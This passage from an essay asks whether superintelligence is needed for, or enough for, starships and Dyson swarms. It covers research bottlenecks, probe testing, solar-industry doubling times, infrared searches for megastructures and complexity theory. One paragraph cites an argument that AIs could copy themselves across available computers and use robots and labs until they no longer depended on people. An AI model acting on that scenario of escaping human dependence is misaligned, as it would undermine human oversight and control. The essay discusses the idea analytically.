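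If the conjecture is true, an ordinary civilisation that keeps going long enough would also find the design, which counts against the claim that superintelligence is necessary. A superintelligence's advantage would mostly be speed, which would make it more likely to finish before something stopped the research.

The history of human research gives some reason to doubt that more thinking brings proportionally more progress. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) discusses a model by the economist Paul Romer that implies growth in proportion to the number of researchers. But American productivity is growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, even though research has expanded. Many economists think that discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. The White House science office appears to blame problems at funding agencies and universities instead. A machine civilisation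 might avoid the institutional problems, but it would still face harder discoveries, and its abilities would need to grow faster than the difficulty does.

In mathematics, AI's abilities do seem to be growing fast enough. AI systems have proved results that had long been open, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), reports that AI companies use such proofs to show off what their models can do. Solving these problems took thought but no new observations or experiments, and a computer can check a proof against formal rules. This is good evidence that more and better thinking can solve problems that had defeated experts, at least when a problem requires only thinking.

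Designing a starship is only partly like this. Engineers can check an orbit or a fuel budget by calculation, but they can't calculate how many large dust grains lie between the stars, and nobody has measured it. Nobody knows how well a replicator would refine rock on a real asteroid, either. A superintelligence could probably produce many designs that fit everything known, but it would need facts it can't get by thinking to find out which of them works.

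### What slows down testing

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discussed this problem in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists use the term marginal return for the extra output that comes from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. Amodei's example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He proposed thinking about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking what else becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. He listed five limiting factors:

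- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines take a certain time to do things, however fast the experimenter thinks.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but can't choose between them without results from accelerators.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
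- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, clinical trials and public fears can delay a technology that already works, as happened with nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expected intelligence to find ways round most of these factors over time, but not the laws of physics. AI might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require animal experiments, or design the particle accelerator that provides the missing data. He forecast that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That is a speed-up of about ten times, compared with the 400 times that Cotra's figure for 2050 implies.

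Some of these limits already affect scientists who use AI. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments. Hall cautions that the sample may contain too many frequent AI users because the scientists came from online panels.

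A growing backlog means that ideas are arriving faster than laboratories can test them. The laboratories may still be testing as many ideas as before, or more, so the backlog doesn't show that discovery has slowed. A better thinker might also shorten the backlog by discarding bad ideas early. In an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu said that the study didn't look at the quality of the hypotheses, but he was optimistic that AI could help choose which ones to test. He also expected faster progress in fields where researchers can do all their testing on a computer. Gamble points out that in physical fields, checking an AI's prediction means doing the experiment.

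Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions with its AI model. Scientists used it most where it already performed well, not on the problems they ranked as hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) that, by the study's estimates, AI could take over 27% to 52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%, if scientists used it fully.

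Simple arithmetic shows why the remaining hours matter so much. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

With f = 0.38 the factor is 1.6, and with f = 0.52 it is 2.1. The study's own estimates for statistics and computer science are close to 2. With everything automated, its estimate rises to 16, which would fit a century of research into about six years. These figures come from scenarios rather than measurements, and a superintelligence could be much better than the AI the scenarios describe. But even the largest of these speed-ups is far below 400.

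In a survey by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, 98% of scientists expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the question was about an imaginary discovery ten years away, so the answers measure expectations rather than any acceleration so far. Liao, Shan and Chatterji also warn that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecked.

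### Five test flights of ten years each

An invented example shows how much better thinking could help with a slow test. Suppose a probe has to prove itself on a ten-year flight, and engineers need five generations of design to get one that works. At a tenth of the speed of light, ten years is enough to cover one light year, a little under a quarter of the distance to Proxima Centauri. Suppose also that human engineers need five years to think out each design. Leaving out construction, the total time is

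T = N × (D/s + F)

where N is the number of design generations, D is the thinking time for each at human speed, s is how many times faster than a human the designer thinks, and F is the length of a flight. For human engineers, T = 5 × (5 + 10) = 75 years. A designer that thinks a thousand times faster finishes each design in under two days, and T falls to 50 years. Thinking a million times faster saves only nine more days. By then the marginal return to speed of thought is almost zero.

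Getting below 50 years requires fewer flights, shorter flights or flights that overlap. The easiest improvement is to launch the next probe as soon as the current one is known to have failed. If the probes report home and faults show up halfway through on average, four failures take about 20 years and the successful flight takes ten, for a total of about 30 years.

Simulation and tests on the ground could replace some flights. Engineers can learn what a dust grain does to a shield by firing grains at one in a laboratory, without sending a probe across a light year. If such work caught the faults that would have ruined three of the flights, two flights would remain, taking 20 years in total. A superintelligence would be much better at this work than human engineers. However, a simulation only reveals faults that follow from what its designers put into it. If large grains are ten times as common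 in space as in the model, a probe that arrives safely in the simulation will fail on the real flight.

Testing many designs in parallel takes more machinery but less foresight. Suppose that after each failure the engineers would choose one of ten possible changes. There are then 10⁴, or 10,000, possible versions of the fifth design, and a civilisation could launch all of them at once and have its answer in ten years. The fleet's kinetic energy would equal about seven hours of humanity's energy use at the 2015 rate if each probe weighed 100 grams, and more than 13,000 years of it if each weighed 1,600 tonnes. A designer with better judgement, who could narrow each choice from ten changes to two, would need only 2⁴, or 16, probes. Launching more probes would not help if the right change were not among the options considered.

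A superintelligence might also need fewer generations of probes, because it could put better instruments on the first one and learn more from each failure. In the best case, its first design would work and it would need only one generation.

| Approach | Years of flight | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Five full flights in a row | 50 | Nothing further |
| Relaunching as soon as a fault appears | 30 | Faults that show up halfway on average |
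| Simulation and ground tests in place of three flights | 20 | Models that include the processes that cause the faults |
| Every version at once | 10 | Enough probes, and a list that includes the right changes |
| A first design that works | 10 | Enough knowledge before the first launch |
| No test flight | 0 | Willingness to risk the real mission |

Better thinking could plausibly cut the 75 years to between 10 and 30, but getting below 10 would require skipping the full test. A civilisation willing to lose probes might well do that and use its first real missions as tests.

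Ten years is an assumption, and it may be unfair to Cotra. A craft at 90% of light speed would cover the same light year in about 13 months, so it would meet the dust much sooner. Parts that wear out with age would still take years to fail, unless engineers could age them artificially. Cotra's forecast is also about developing such a craft, which might only mean building the first one.

The sufficiency claim has no deadline, so a delay of 50 years hardly matters to it, though it is a problem for forecasts of a year or two. The replicator could cause longer delays than the flight. Freitas's design would take 500 years to copy itself, so confirming that it works would take at least that long. A superintelligence would have good reason to look for a replicator that copies itself quickly, even if it was worse in other ways.

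### Intelligence and power

A tested design still needs someone to build it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence to how AI will affect the world. Modern humans are biologically much like prehistoric ones, but their knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. By the same reasoning, an AI in a data centre could know how to build a starship and still be unable to mine the ore for it.

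Some definitions of superintelligence don't settle whether the AI would have the resources it needs. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* describes an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year "if given independent control of resources like labs and factories". The premise about resources is that the AI will get this control, either because people hand it over or in some other way.

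Those who expect rapid change reply that a superintelligence could start with the technology people have already built. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It about the dangers of superintelligence, points out that AIs can copy themselves onto as many computers as are available. They could then use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing laboratories to develop their own biotechnology, until they no longer depended on people. Humans built an industrial civilisation without any of these tools to begin with, after starting out naked on the savannah.

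I find this argument persuasive about whether a superintelligence could acquire an industry, but less persuasive about how soon, because human factories would limit the speed of the early work.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages: AIs first direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally nanotechnology replaces the robots. Forethought expects this to happen later and more slowly than the rapid growth in AI's abilities, although physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks.

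Narayanan and Kapoor's framework may also fit superintelligence less well than it fits present-day AI. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk defending the framework, makes an exception for a future discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, the process Good described. Such a discontinuity could easily produce a superintelligence. The superintelligence would still need power as well as intelligence, but the slow spread of electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly it could gain that power.

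### How fast a robot-built solar industry could double

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an article for AI Frontiers, Binder (2026) used standard data on US industry to estimate that output could double about once a year without any new inventions if machines did all the work. He also calculated that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

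In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026), Binder asked how much faster energy production could grow with better technology. Building a power system takes energy, and this limits how fast the system can multiply. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it repays its energy in ten days. An industry that puts all its energy into making more panels can grow no faster than 1/P, where P is the payback time, so its doubling time is at least

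P × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 P

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and most of their mass helps them survive decades outdoors. Binder designed a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film with two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and robots would roll it out over the ground and staple it down. The whole system, including iron-air batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. The doubling time is longer because it also accounts for the factories and delays.

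| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, lines and batteries | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| Production delays and factory construction time as well | 16 days |

Binder also tried other versions of the system and added transport delays of up to twelve days at every step. The shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

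These figures are limits on how fast the industry could grow, not predictions. Binder thinks that robots, vehicles and computer chips could hold growth back more than energy does, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. One catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present power use, although seawater contains more iodine and other panel designs could do without caesium. The Effective Altruism Forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion to be possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

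Superhuman thinking contributes little to the estimate. Most of the improvement comes from plentiful robot labour and thin panels that wear out quickly. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the energy that thermodynamics requires, and decades of engineering have barely changed that. If every process reached its theoretical minimum, the payback time would fall by a factor of three or four. A superintelligence could look for a different design, but it couldn't make the same materials with less energy than that minimum.

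A Dyson swarm would take many more doublings than Earth has room for. By Binder's figures, panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from the present 18 terawatts. At 16 days per doubling, that would take less than five months. Reaching the Sun's full output would take another 36 doublings, or about 19 months at the same pace and 36 years at one doubling a year. Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about Mercury give a pace between these two, roughly one doubling every six months.

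Binder's system couldn't carry out those 36 doublings, because it depends on Earth's ores, fossil carbon for its plastics and air for its batteries. Waste heat would also rule out dismantling Mercury in 19 months, unless the swarm needed only a tiny part of the planet. To estimate a realistic doubling time in space, someone would first have to design a replicator that works there.

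## What the absence of visible megastructures shows

If superintelligent civilisations reliably build Dyson swarms, and such civilisations are common, astronomers should be able to find some of the swarms. So far they have confirmed none. How much this counts against the sufficiency claim depends on what else is true, because the expectation of seeing a swarm rests on five premises:

1. Intelligent civilisations are common, and many are much older than ours.
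2. Some of them become superintelligent.
3. Superintelligent civilisations reliably build megastructures.
4. The structures last long enough for some to exist now.
5. Our searches would have found them.

At least one of these premises must be false, but the absence of visible megastructures doesn't show which one. Only the premise about building is part of the sufficiency claim.

| Explanation | Premise it denies |
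|---|---|
| Life or intelligence is extremely rare | Civilisations are common |
| Civilisations die out before they build advanced AI | Some become superintelligent |
| Technology levels off early | Some become superintelligent, or those that do can build |
| Nobody needs a star's worth of energy | Superintelligent civilisations build |
| Advanced minds retreat into small, dense computers | Superintelligent civilisations build |
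| Civilisations are saving their energy for a colder universe | Superintelligent civilisations build, at least for now |
| Swarms soon break up | The structures last |
| Swarms are too cold, sparse or distant to notice | Our searches would have found them |

Replicating probes make the absence of visible megastructures harder to explain. If they work, one old civilisation could have filled the Galaxy with swarms by now. If launches between galaxies are as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg calculated, that civilisation could have started in another galaxy.

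### Looking for waste heat

Astronomers mostly search for the waste heat that Dyson described. If a swarm catches a fraction γ of its star's light, the star looks dimmer by that fraction and the swarm glows with a power of

L_swarm = γ × L_star

A swarm at room temperature would glow most strongly at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, so an ordinary star surrounded by one would seem to give off too much infrared.

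Wright recounts the early searches, which used data from the IRAS satellite. One team checked 384 nearby Sun-like stars and found no good candidates. Another examined sources across the whole sky and concluded that its four best candidates were probably distant red giants. Astronomers have also looked for galaxies full of swarms, in one case by checking more than 100 galaxies for missing starlight, but have found no particularly good candidates.

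The largest recent search is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2022 its team analysed more than 100 million stars and concluded that, in the most favourable case, at most about 1 in 100,000 has a swarm. This limit is loose, because the Milky Way has roughly 100 billion stars and could contain a million swarms without exceeding it.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) then looked for individual swarms among about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly 1,000 light years. WISE, an infrared space telescope, had detected about 320,000 of these stars at both 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared them with 220,745 models of stars with swarms, and about 11,000 of the stars fitted well. A neural network removed stars in dusty nebulae, and further checks removed weak signals and visible overlaps with other objects. The seven remaining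 candidates, labelled A to G, are all red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars.

*Project Hephaistos* (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) added three weaker candidates, H, I and J. All ten turned out to be ordinary adult red dwarfs. The five with detailed spectra showed no sign of youth, so the infrared probably did not come from the dusty discs common around young stars.

A dusty galaxy behind the star is the likely explanation for most of the ten. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2024) reports radio sources close to A, B and G, and red dwarfs rarely produce such emission. The best evidence comes from James Webb Space Telescope observations of D and E, reported in *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026), which revealed a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. Star D supplied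 about 80% of the light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15 micrometres, where most of the light came from the galaxy. A swarm of the expected temperature would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small to show up as a separate object.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the others against older images. Together, these studies leave the candidates as follows:

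| Candidates | What astronomers found |
|---|---|
| D, E | Background galaxies, confirmed by the Webb telescope |
| G | An active galaxy more than five arcseconds from the star |
| B, C | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| A | A radio source almost exactly in line with the star, probably an active galaxy |
| H, J | Faint objects nearby that may account for the infrared |
| F, I | No clear explanation yet |

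F and I give little reason for hope, because checks of older images also found no clear contamination of D and E, and both proved to be false alarms.

Suazo and colleagues had expected only two or three such coincidences because they applied the odds of 1.2 in 100,000 only to about 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detectable only because a galaxy behind them added its light. The same odds applied to all 5 million stars give about 60 cases. That figure is too high, since other checks would have removed many of them, but it makes seven false alarms unsurprising.

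The search was also limited to swarms at 100 to 700 K that capture at least 10% of their star's light. A swarm that captured 1% of the Sun's light would fall below that threshold, yet it would supply more than 200 billion times the power humanity used in 2015. The search therefore provides little evidence about civilisations that build on an enormous scale but stop well short of a full swarm.

### Radical mundanity

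Corbet explains the silence by what he calls "radical mundanity". His two main premises are that technology levels off well short of using a star's full energy output, and that a modest number of civilisations in the Galaxy are close to that limit.

To support the first premise, he cites evidence that scientific papers and patents are becoming less disruptive, that progress in computer chips is slowing, and that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. He also doubts that future discoveries will transform technology as electricity did. Physicists may learn what dark matter is made of, for example, without finding any use for it.

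The trend in papers and patents is a poor guide to a civilisation whose machines do the research. A lack of new physics wouldn't rule out a Dyson swarm, since Armstrong and Sandberg's design relies on known physics and a self-copying factory. Corbet's explanation works only if technology stops short of that factory or nobody wants to use it to build a swarm.

Corbet discusses AI only briefly. He thinks a technological singularity, meaning runaway progress driven by AI, may never happen, and that if it does, it will change the virtual world far more than the physical one. Industry may well lag behind AI, as Forethought also expects, but even a thousand-year lag would hardly matter for civilisations millions of years older than ours. The physical world would have to stay largely unchanged permanently to explain the absence of visible megastructures.

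The second premise rests on the Copernican principle, the idea that humanity's place in the universe is nothing special. Corbet reasons that the number of civilisations should be far more than one and far fewer than 10 billion, and takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 100,000, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. The principle is also weaker here than it looks, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence arose, however rare such planets are. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković warn in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that ignoring this kind of selection effect can bias answers.

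Corbet admits that replicating probes may be the weakest part of his argument. For his argument to hold, civilisations must either be close enough together to halt one another's exploration or all decide against sending such probes. He suggests boredom and fear as reasons to stop. After meeting enough civilisations much like itself, a civilisation would gain little from finding another, while its probes might still turn dangerous. In his toy model, 100,000 civilisations are spread evenly through the Galaxy and each loses interest after 100 encounters. A civilisation whose probes advance at 0.1% of light speed would reach that point after 1.85 million years, when its probes had travelled about 560 parsecs. It would typically explore a thousandth of the Galaxy.

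Suppose each of the 100,000 civilisations decides independently whether to send probes that never stop. For at least an even chance that none of them does, each must have at most about a 1 in 144,000 chance of doing so. The silence would be easier to explain if all civilisations discovered the same strong reason to refrain, but boredom seems to depend too much on temperament to be that reason.

### Would anyone want a whole star's energy?

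Even a civilisation that could build a swarm needs a motive to do so. Bostrom argues that resources help with almost any goal, and Sandberg and colleagues describe how. A civilisation that values happiness could use extra matter and energy to support more happy minds. One that values knowledge could use them to process and store more information. Even one that values actions for their own sake needs resources to act. If a goal can always be achieved to a greater degree, a civilisation pursuing it has no obvious point at which to stop gathering resources.

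Other goals do have such a point. In *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature*, Kopparapu and colleagues (2024) used an estimate that human well-being may peak when each person uses about 75 gigajoules of energy a year. At that rate, 30 billion people would need 2,250 exajoules a year, less than four times what the world used in 2022. Present-day solar panels covering 8.9% of Earth's land could supply that much. The Sun's total output is about five trillion times as large as that demand. Kopparapu, quoted by the blog Centauri Dreams, concluded that civilisations "may not feel compelled to expand all over the galaxy".

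Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, treat the Kardashev scale as an upper limit on how much starlight a civilisation could harvest, without implying that any civilisation will approach it. Energy use and territory also need not grow together. In their ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now, energy use ranges from a twentieth of today's to about 17,000 times as much. In one scenario, humanity extends from Mercury to the edge of the solar system but uses only about three times as much energy as today. Even the scenario with the highest energy use needs only about a billionth of the Sun's output.

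Waste heat is another reason for a civilisation to limit its growth. One estimate is that 1% annual growth in energy use would make Earth uninhabitable in about a thousand years. But waste heat could also push a civilisation to spread into space, where it can shed heat more easily.

These studies show that a comfortable human civilisation doesn't need a swarm, but they don't show that a superintelligence wouldn't want one. Ten scenarios that start from present-day Earth are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of what civilisations do. A follow-up study, also titled *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), warns that alien technology may have little or no overlap with ours. The disagreement with Bostrom is mainly about whether a powerful civilisation's goals can be satisfied. A modest amount of energy is enough for goals like a human's wish for a warm house, but a civilisation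 that wants as many happy minds as possible would want the energy of more than one star.

Variety within a civilisation makes restraint less likely. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that even if 99.999% of people saw no value in building replicating probes, thousands would still want to. Restraint would then require a government able to stop them or a project too large for a small group. The objection is stronger for probes than for swarms, because a few launches could be enough.

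### Small minds and cold computers

The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis is that advanced civilisations move into ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computing until outsiders can no longer detect them. Centauri Dreams reports a similar argument by the physicist Frank Wilczek. In a computer that takes ten billion steps a second, light travels about three centimetres between steps, so the parts of a fast mind that must exchange up-to-date information have to be close together. Wilczek also thinks advanced quantum computers would work best somewhere cold and dark, far from any star.

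Wilczek's argument about distance implies a limit on the size of a single mind, but not on the number of minds. A civilisation could still put a fast, compact computer on every collector in a Dyson swarm, so the argument is a better reason to doubt that anyone would build one star-sized brain than that anyone would build a swarm. It would explain the absence of visible megastructures only if civilisations also wanted few such minds or found ways to run them on very little energy.

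Sandberg and colleagues propose that civilisations may want enormous amounts of computation and be waiting to do it. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy in which some animals pass hot summers. It starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Space is now at about 3 K and will cool as the universe expands, reaching a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K in roughly 1.4 trillion years. By then, each joule could power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today. A patient civilisation would therefore expand quickly to secure its raw materials, then shut down almost everything until the universe had cooled.

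This explanation is consistent with Bostrom's argument about resources and still predicts that we would see no megastructures. But it works only if the civilisation keeps its members in agreement, defends its territory against rivals, and leaves almost no trace while it sleeps. Sandberg and colleagues offer a test. Sleeping civilisations should suppress natural processes that waste resources they will want later, and astronomers could look for signs of that.

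In 2019, the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson published an objection that removes most of the reason to wait. Erasing a bit means moving disorder out of the computer and into something else. The calculation assumes that the disorder has to go into the cold background of space, which takes an amount of energy that depends on temperature. But today's universe is full of systems far from maximum disorder, which can absorb one bit of it for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of space. Waiting doesn't improve that rate. Sandberg and colleagues had noted that an ordered store of something other than energy could be used for erasure, but thought that making one would presumably take work unless it occurred naturally. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel point out that many such stores already occur naturally.

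A civilisation might still have other reasons to wait, but without the 10³⁰-fold gain there is little reason to expect many civilisations to make the same choice.

### How much the silence should change our minds

Bayes' rule shows how far the silence should lower confidence in the sufficiency claim. Compare two simple hypotheses. On the "reliable" hypothesis, each superintelligent civilisation has a 50% chance of having a visible swarm. On the "unreliable" hypothesis, the chance is 1%. Suppose the two start out equally likely, there are N such civilisations among the stars searched, and the search would have found any swarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of the reliable hypothesis is

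0.5ᴺ / (0.5ᴺ + 0.99ᴺ)

| Superintelligent civilisations among the stars searched | Probability of the reliable hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

Corbet's figure of 100,000 civilisations among roughly 100 billion stars means one per million stars, or about five among the 5 million stars that Suazo and colleagues searched. If all five were superintelligent, the probability of the reliable hypothesis would fall from 50% to 3%. But if the search could detect only one swarm in five, because the others were too cold or too sparse, the probability would fall only to 37%.

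Nobody knows N, so the calculation should include that uncertainty as well. Suppose it is equally likely that civilisations are common, with five among the stars searched, or so rare that there are none. There are then four possibilities, each starting at 25%:

| Possibility | Chance of finding no swarm | Probability after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Common and reliable | 3% | 1% |
| Common and unreliable | 95% | 32% |
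| Rare and reliable | 100% | 34% |
| Rare and unreliable | 100% | 34% |

The search nearly rules out the combination of common civilisations and reliable building, but it barely distinguishes between the other three combinations. If civilisations are rare, the sky looks empty whether or not superintelligence leads to swarms, so rarity explains the empty sky at least as well as a lack of ability or desire to build. The overall probability of the reliable hypothesis falls only from 50% to about 35%. It would fall to 48% for someone who began 90% sure that civilisations were rare, and to 12% for someone who began 90% sure that they were common.

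If telescopes found that life had started independently on several nearby planets, we would have one less reason to expect few civilisations, and the absence of visible megastructures would be stronger evidence against the sufficiency claim. The effect would be limited if simple life rarely becomes intelligent.

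## What a large civilisation would need computation for

The empty sky is evidence about the sufficiency claim but not about the necessity claim, that starships and megastructures require superintelligence or a great deal of computation. The necessity claim rests mainly on an argument about what big projects and growing economies require.

### The argument from planning, resources and growth

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, studied "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet or larger. He argued that a "growing civilization will need more information processing" because its parts compete for scarce resources such as metal, energy, memory or attention. Each part gains by expanding the supply, but the expansion creates new demands and so more competition. Sandberg expected this loop to make information processing grow exponentially until it reached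 the limits of physics or technology, or the civilisation entered some other regime.

Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, reached a similar conclusion from the study of culture. In a chapter of Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), he proposed the intelligence principle, which holds that maintaining, improving and perpetuating knowledge and intelligence is "the central driving force of cultural evolution". He expected any society that could raise its intelligence to do so, because knowledge brings advantages and a society that held back might lose out to rivals or to its own AI. The principle is a conjecture, since Dick admitted that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted and that he was extrapolating from current trends.

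Together, the two arguments come to something like this:

1. Large projects need planning.
2. Scarce resources need allocating.
3. Growth makes both tasks bigger.
4. Planning and allocating are forms of computation.
5. So a growing civilisation needs ever more computation.

The problem is in the fourth step, where Sandberg used "computation" in a broad sense that counts economic activity, art and emotion as information processing. In this sense, even medieval masons computed when they built cathedrals with geometry and rules of thumb, so the conclusion is nearly trivial. To reach the same conclusion about explicit calculation by machines, someone would have to show that brains, markets and habits can't do the planning at the required scale.

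The step about growth is also open to doubt. In *Against the Empire* (2008), Milan Ćirković quoted Dick's principle but argued that a civilisation that was no longer biological would lose most of the biological motives for spreading, and might be more like a city-state than an empire. It could still want more computation, but it would have no growing territory to plan for.

### Counting plans and finding good ones

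Planning seems to require enormous computation because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the size of the project. A project with n yes-or-no decisions has 2ⁿ possible plans. Sixty tasks can be done in about 8 × 10⁸¹ different orders, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

But a huge number of possibilities doesn't always make the best one hard to find. Suppose engineers want to connect 50 mines with the cheapest network of power lines. There are 50⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10⁸¹, ways to connect them without any loops. The engineers can always find the cheapest by listing the 1,225 possible lines from lowest cost to highest and going down the list, building each line unless it would close a loop.

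Other problems have no known shortcut. The standard example is 3-SAT, which has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three variables. A condition might be "build the furnace, or import the steel, or leave out the tank". The task is to find out whether any set of choices satisfies every condition. Many design and scheduling problems translate into 3-SAT. A fast method for it, meaning one whose running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of n, would give fast methods for thousands of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

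The conjecture, even if true, concerns only the worst case. A problem counts as hard if no fast method solves it for every input, but the inputs engineers meet may be much easier. Chip designers, for example, routinely use software that solves problems of this type with millions of variables.

The basic hardness results are also about exact answers, and good-enough answers can be much easier to find. Suppose a swarm's collectors use two radio channels, and the builders want as many neighbouring pairs as possible to be on different channels. Finding the best assignment is hard in the worst case, but a known fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Another conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture, implies that no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. In *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced a talk by Dana Moshkovitz on a proof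 of the conjecture. Whether or not it is true, the problem is easy for builders who can accept losing an eighth of the benefit.

Even a rough answer is hard to guarantee for some problems, such as finding the largest set of components that are all compatible with one another. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can always find a set even 1% as large as the largest one. To conclude from such results that a Dyson swarm needs vast computation, someone would also have to show that building one involves such a problem, that the hard cases come up in practice, and that no design that avoids them would be good enough.

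### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many claims about hard problems relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, it held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially in the worst case. For 3-SAT with n variables, every method would need at least about 2^(δn) steps on some inputs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Researchers used the hypothesis to work out the minimum time needed to solve many other problems.

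In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gave the running time of its algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(δn). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model and formalised in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Anthropic's algorithm also counts a puzzle's solutions.

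This removes the support for every result that assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, SETH. Some planning problems that seemed to require exponential time may not require it. Results that assume only P ≠ NP still stand. The refutation doesn't show that P = NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*

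The new algorithm makes no practical difference to planners. With a million variables, exhaustive search tries about 10^301,000 combinations. Aaronson's formula gives about 10^117,000 steps for the new algorithm, which is still far too many to run. Even that figure overstates the improvement. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

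### Predicting chaotic systems

A planner also has to predict what will happen, and in chaotic systems extra calculation soon stops helping. Small errors in such a system grow exponentially, so the time over which a prediction is useful is about

t = τ ln(Δ/δ)

where δ is the error in the first measurement, Δ is the largest error the planner can accept, and τ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. For the inner planets, τ is around five million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in about 115 million years. Measuring the position a million times more accurately would add only 69 million years to the forecast. A bigger computer with the same measurement would add almost nothing.

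Builders can often avoid the problem by measuring repeatedly and correcting as they go. This replaces one enormous calculation with many small ones, but a swarm that relies on it has to keep adjusting its course.

### Planners and prices

Economists have argued for a century about how much calculation it takes to allocate resources. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally. Without a market for machines and raw materials, it would have no prices for them, and without prices its planners couldn't tell whether a railway was worth the steel. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up.

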